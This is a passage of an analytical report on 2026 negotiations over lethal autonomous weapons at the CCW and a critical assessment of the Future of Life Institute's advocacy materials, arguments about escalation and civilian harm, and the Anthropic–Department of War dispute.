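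On 29 October the First Committee asked the CCW's parties to go on to negotiate an instrument. The vote, with 163 in favour, was a kind of instruction to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres also asked in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

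Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never did adopt one. On the main question, delegates had three plans before them:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, with 25 days of talks in 2027.
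- A compromise proposal would have produced a draft protocol by 2028.
- The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the compromise had a clear majority early in the week. The text then got shorter, and by Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning they were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal status left open. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate",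 and the phrase that Guterres had asked for was gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The final bargaining took place behind closed doors, and the official report does not name the states that objected. But Løvold's account fits Russia's declared opposition to any binding instrument, and Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. The United States had put its position in writing, so no inside source is needed to establish it.

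The GGE must now write an instrument by 2028, meeting for ten days a year, and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. This is some progress, since the group's previous task was only to list elements. Russia and the United States can each still block the recommendation, because the GGE has to agree it by consensus. Løvold wrote that the two countries "got what they had sought". That is a fair description of the power they kept, but it is too strong for the United States, which had wanted states to settle on a non-binding text and take until 2031.

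Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, speaking for FLI, told the Associated Press that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". In a separate statement he blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement". The new mandate requires a document, so "just talk" is unfair, but his complaint about consensus is hard to dispute. The joint deadline passed without a treaty or even an agreement to start negotiating one.

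### Would a treaty work without the main military powers?

Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. If they did, Russia and the United States would probably stay away, and China might too. FLI answers that a treaty can influence states outside it, and bases this argument on the ban on anti-personnel mines.

India's example offers some support for this. India has not joined the mine ban, but it told the First Committee in 2023 that it had stopped exporting the mines the ban covers and shared the goal of a world without them. It also said that it no longer made mines that detectors cannot find, but a CCW protocol that India has joined requires this. Its example is therefore partly evidence for rules that the military powers help to write. Egypt, which is also outside the ban, still objected that the ban's supporters had drawn it up outside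 the UN. A treaty negotiated in the General Assembly would at least avoid that objection.

The mine ban's recent history is worse for FLI's argument. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the treaty. They had accepted the ban for years while Russia stayed outside it, but changed course once they thought they might have to fight Russia. They could face the same choice over autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained on the 2024 resolution, along with Romania and Ukraine, but by 2025 only Poland of the six was still abstaining.

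Compliance would also be harder to check. A deminer can dig up a mine and identify it, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Munro and Hehir acknowledged in April 2026 that outsiders cannot fully know how a military is using AI unless it tells them. If a government suspects its enemy of using banned software and could install the same software on its own drones overnight, it has a strong reason to do so.

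However, a two-tier treaty would require less of its members than the mine ban does. Poland could keep guns that shoot down missiles and, within limits, munitions that search for tanks, but it would give up weapons that select people as targets. A frightened government might not accept even that, but it would have less reason to leave the treaty than if it had renounced all autonomous weapons. A ban on selling such weapons to armed groups could also be useful even if the great powers did not join.

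日本時事新聞 made the opposing case from Japan's point of view, arguing that if China, North Korea, Russia and the United States all stayed outside, Japan would accept limits on its own weapons while its neighbours' weapons remained unrestricted. That is a good reason for Japan to want those countries in the negotiations, but agreement in the CCW would not guarantee that they joined, because states decide separately whether to accept each of the convention's protocols. The convention has 128 parties, but by May 2026 only 111 states had joined its 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

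## What did FLI publish to persuade diplomats and the public, and how reliable is it?

### Autonomous Weapons Watch

On 28 March 2024 FLI launched Autonomous Weapons Watch, an online database of weapons and their manufacturers. Munro and Hehir announced it in the first issue of their newsletter as a resource for journalists, policymakers and the general public. FLI compiles the database from open sources and includes land, air and sea weapons. Some of the weapons are in conflict zones, some belong to armed forces that have not used them, and others are still experimental. FLI also promised quarterly reports on trends.

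FLI said it would track "the most concerning autonomous weapons", but its announcement gave no criteria for "concerning" or "autonomous". Such criteria would help readers judge the six machines from the database pictured on the cover of the diplomats' guide. They include Elbit's Lanius, a small Israeli drone that can carry explosives into a building, and Hanwha's Arion-SMET, a South Korean vehicle built mainly to haul equipment for infantry. Both can navigate on their own, but that alone does not make either one an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

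FLI knew about the difficulty. In its earlier article *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, the researcher Heather Roff complained that nobody really knew what "select" meant in the Pentagon's definition, and asked whether it meant "detect". The two words differ, because a camera can detect twenty vehicles without choosing one to destroy.

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), handles this problem better. It separates autonomy by function: movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation between machines, and monitoring of a machine's own condition. It also classifies how people can command a weapon. Under this scheme, the equipment carrier would count as autonomous in its movement, but a researcher would need separate evidence to call its gun autonomous. However, SIPRI's dataset is nine years old,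 while FLI has added new weapons to its own since 2024.

Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) took a third approach, presenting ten examples under a title that leaves open whether each one is an autonomous weapon. It found that production had spread from the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel to China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe. FLI's database is useful for following that spread, but its entries can't be used to count autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them.

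### One entry: the Spear 3 missile

In April 2025 FLI added the Spear 3, a cruise missile that the European company MBDA makes for combat aircraft, together with MBDA's Orchestrike software. Munro and Hehir used it to illustrate a trend towards "autonomous missiles" that seek and engage targets. They wrote that such missiles appeared to fly "too fast for human operators to maintain control from afar".

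MBDA described the product differently, saying the software would let the missiles collaborate "while keeping a human operator in the loop", according to ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024). Scott (2024), in *Farnborough 2024*, explained that the missiles would share information in flight, which MBDA expected to make them faster to use, harder to shoot down and more lethal. The software was also at an early stage, and Hill (2024), in *Orchestrike AI unveiled for the first time on SPEAR cruise missile*, reported that MBDA was about to demonstrate the concept in a simulator.

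FLI's point about speed is weak. Aviation Week's *Spear 3 Missile Will Be MBDA's First Collaborative Orchestrike Weapon* noted that MBDA originally designed the missile so that the launch aircraft could retask it in flight. A missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which is long enough for a crew to redirect it, though probably not to check what its sensor has found in the last few seconds.

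Whether the Spear 3 is an autonomous weapon depends on what the pilot tells it to do. If the pilot assigns four missiles to four particular radar vehicles, and the missiles use Orchestrike to coordinate their routes and arrival times, the ICRC's definition does not apply because a person has chosen every target. If the pilot instead sends the same four missiles to search a valley for any radar vehicle and lets them divide up whatever they find, the definition applies, even though the pilot is still watching.

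MBDA's assurance does not settle the matter either, because "in the loop" could mean that a person approves each target, or only that someone launches the missiles and can call them off. MBDA also has a commercial reason to sound reassuring. Under SIPRI's scheme, the publicity shows that the machines cooperate, but not whether targeting is autonomous.

Aurel Sari, a specialist in international law, gives another reason to distrust a simple label. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a series of stages in which military and legal criteria narrow a pool of candidates. On this view, selection is never fully automatic, even in an autonomous system. For the missiles in the valley, people would already have decided where to search and what to search for. A more informative database would record whether people or the machine controls each stage.

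### What a weapon can do and what its users let it do

Even a carefully researched entry could not show how much control anyone exercised in a real attack. Bullfrog, for example, is an American gun that shoots down drones. In November 2024 Munro and Hehir wrote that it seemed likely to become the first publicly known lethal autonomous weapon in the US arsenal, but they also reported that it could operate with or without a person in the loop. Its specifications don't show which mode a unit chose. The ICRC's definition covers the automatic missile-defence guns that American warships have carried for decades, so Bullfrog would not be the first under that definition.

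Munro and Hehir noted in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that confirmation from the manufacturer would not be enough either, because outsiders would still need the military to say how much autonomy it had used. They suggested some clues to autonomy, including an unusually large number of strikes, the use of swarms, and the absence of a stable data link or satellite signal.

These clues are weaker evidence than they seem. A military can increase its number of strikes by using software that only recommends targets to people. A drone without a radio link may still have a pilot, because both sides in Ukraine fly drones on long fibre-optic cables that emit no radio signal. Munro and Hehir called autonomous navigation and engagement "highly probable" when the link is missing, which is too strong a claim about engagement. Investigators usually need to examine the wreckage and its software to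 tell whether a weapon acted autonomously, as they did after the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

### The website, the newsletter, the guide and the film

FLI wrote autonomousweapons.org for people new to the subject. The website explains what the weapons are, what risks they pose and what governments could do about them. The *Autonomous Weapons Newsletter* is for policymakers, journalists and diplomats. It combines reports from UN meetings with weapons news and reading lists. Its style is chatty, and it once included a haiku about deadlock in Geneva.

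Munro and Hehir called the newsletter monthly at first, but stopped doing so in February 2025. They published eleven numbered editions between March 2024 and 27 May 2025, then nothing until 2 April 2026, when they welcomed readers back without explaining the break. As a result, no edition came out in the autumn of 2025, when the United States began voting against the General Assembly resolutions.

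*A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* is for officials who change posts every few years and must learn new subjects quickly. FLI mailed printed copies to embassies in August 2024, offered more at the GGE's meeting in Geneva, and sent copies to New York missions in time for that autumn's General Assembly. The guide is a clear introduction with a timeline, a comparison of forums, and summaries of national positions.

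Its references need checking, however. The footnote for FLI's statement that autonomous weapons are "uniquely susceptible" to cyberattack cites an Ipsos opinion poll. The poll presumably belongs to the previous point, about public opposition, which has no footnote. For the American view that existing law is sufficient, FLI cites a working paper by ten other delegations, including Argentina and the Philippines. The United States does hold that view, so only the reference is wrong. FLI also cites its own database, alongside a Politico article, as evidence that Israel is developing and using autonomous weapons.

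The guide lists Norway as a supporter of a treaty because its government had promised to help regulate the weapons. But three months earlier, Munro and Hehir had criticised Norway for telling the Vienna conference that existing law was enough. The newsletter also contains errors. Its first issue named STM, which makes the Kargu-2, as the producer of the Bayraktar TB2 drone. Baykar, another Turkish company, makes the TB2. None of these errors undermines the case for a treaty, but a diplomat new to the post is unlikely to notice them. Such a reader should use the guide to find documents and then quote those documents directly.

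FLI released its next film, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them* (2025), on 26 March 2025, less than seven weeks before the UN consultations in New York. It is about the movement for a treaty and includes interviews with Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN, Sierra Leone's foreign minister Timothy Musa Kabba and the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt. These interviews give it more authority on diplomacy than the earlier films, which depicted fictional attacks. But Kabba and Kmentt represent governments that were leading the push for a treaty, so the film is not a representative survey of what states think.

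### Could faster weapons start a war?

In the guide, FLI warns of "flash wars", in which one side's autonomous system moves unexpectedly, the other side's system treats the movement as an attack and responds, and the fighting escalates before anyone can intervene. Peter Asaro of Stop Killer Robots has compared this to a stock market crash in which trading programs react to each other until the exchange halts trading. The comparison makes the danger easy to understand, but war has no neutral operator who can stop both sides.

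FLI supports the warning with *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. FLI quotes the study's finding that "the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation". The quotation is fair, but the finding comes from a wargame, in which people played governments and commanders in an imagined crisis. A wargame can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how often real ones would. RAND also found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, so human decisions contributed to the danger.

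The risk also depends on what a machine is allowed to attack. A gun that can fire only at missiles approaching its own ship is much less likely to widen a conflict than a drone that may cross a border and strike the launcher. FLI's evidence therefore supports requiring human approval for attacks that could start or widen a war. It provides less support for restricting short-range defences, where the crew could die waiting for approval.

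*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes a slower route to war. If machines replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's own people die, and its leaders risk less politically by launching an offensive war. This argument does not depend on a malfunction and would also apply to remotely piloted weapons, so a treaty on autonomy alone would leave part of the problem in place.

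### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

FLI uses the same RAND finding to rebut what it calls the myth that autonomous weapons will reduce civilian deaths. The finding doesn't rebut this, because it is about how a conflict spreads, while supporters of the technology mostly claim that it can make individual attacks more accurate.

FLI gives too little attention to the case against a ban. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine has no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and that, because it does not have to protect its own life, it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier would shoot. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate, that munitions could deactivate themselves if they missed their targets, and that robots could reduce the need for troops under fire to shoot back immediately.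 Israel also sees military advantages in the weapons. By these arguments, a ban could rule out a weapon that would have killed fewer bystanders than the available alternative.

FLI's own newsletter contains evidence for this case. In February 2025, Munro and Hehir reported UN findings that short-range drones had caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine the previous month than any other weapon. These drones carried live cameras, and their pilots could in principle tell civilians from soldiers, but this human control did not protect the people the drones hit.

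Critics reply that image recognition can fail in ways a person would not. Zachary Kallenborn has said that a single pixel can be enough to confuse a civilian with a combatant. Recognizing a target is also not enough to satisfy the law, which forbids commanders to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Megha Arora, who worked on responsible AI at the military software company Palantir, said "you can't programme it into code". Critics can answer the evidence from Ukraine by saying that a commander willing to attack civilians could program a machine to do it, and that a court might then struggle to decide who was guilty. The lawyer Harold Koh warned in Vienna that everyone involved could "disclaim responsibility".

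Human Rights Watch adds that police forces are likely to use autonomous weapons, and accuracy would not excuse killing someone whom officers could arrest.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing civilian deaths per attack with total civilian deaths, which also depend on the number of attacks. If autonomy halved the deaths per attack but allowed three times as many attacks, the total would rise by half. According to Munro and Hehir, the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 strikes in four days in the war in Iran, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. AI helped with the targeting, though it may often have only suggested targets to people.

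FLI concedes in the guide that better technology may help autonomous weapons comply with the law of war, after a possibly long period of indiscriminate attacks. It then argues that a machine better at telling people apart would also be a better tool for genocide. This is a serious argument, because a more accurate weapon is better at finding whatever matches the target profile its user enters, but it concerns misuse. FLI still accepts that a law-abiding army might one day harm fewer civilians with these weapons, so "unproven" would have been a fairer word than "myth".

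### Who paid attention?

FLI's publications brought its staff some media attention. According to FLI, Hehir discussed escalation on BBC Newsnight and the case for a treaty on an Axios podcast. In September 2024, FLI hosted an event in Berlin for German parliamentarians, diplomats and researchers.

The newsletter's influence on governments is harder to show. In the summer of 2024 Munro and Hehir repeatedly urged states to endorse Austria's summary of the Vienna conference, and gave other readers a one-page appeal to send to their foreign ministries. In August they reported that Cambodia, Colombia, Lesotho, Pakistan, Portugal and Samoa had endorsed the summary within two weeks. Austria's deadline of 15 August could explain the timing as well as their appeal could, and Austria's embassies were also collecting endorsements. The newsletter may have reminded some officials to act, but nothing suggests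 that it changed a government's policy.

### The dispute over Anthropic

When the newsletter returned in April 2026, its main subject was a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and OpenAI announced its own contract with the department. More than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal.

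Munro and Hehir did not treat Anthropic as an ally. They pointed out that the company objected to fully autonomous weapons because current systems were too unreliable and Congress had not provided proper oversight. Anthropic did not rule out such weapons in the future, and it accepted the use of its models for automated targeting and recommending decisions. FLI wants a permanent ban on weapons that target people, even if the software improves.

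They concluded that "we cannot rely on a single private company" to decide what is acceptable, and that governments must set the limits through national laws and international agreements. OpenAI's contract supports the first point, since one supplier's refusal does little if a competitor accepts the work. The second is harder to put into practice, because in this case the government was asking for fewer restrictions. Congress could still limit what the department does, whichever company supplies the software, without Russia's agreement in Geneva.
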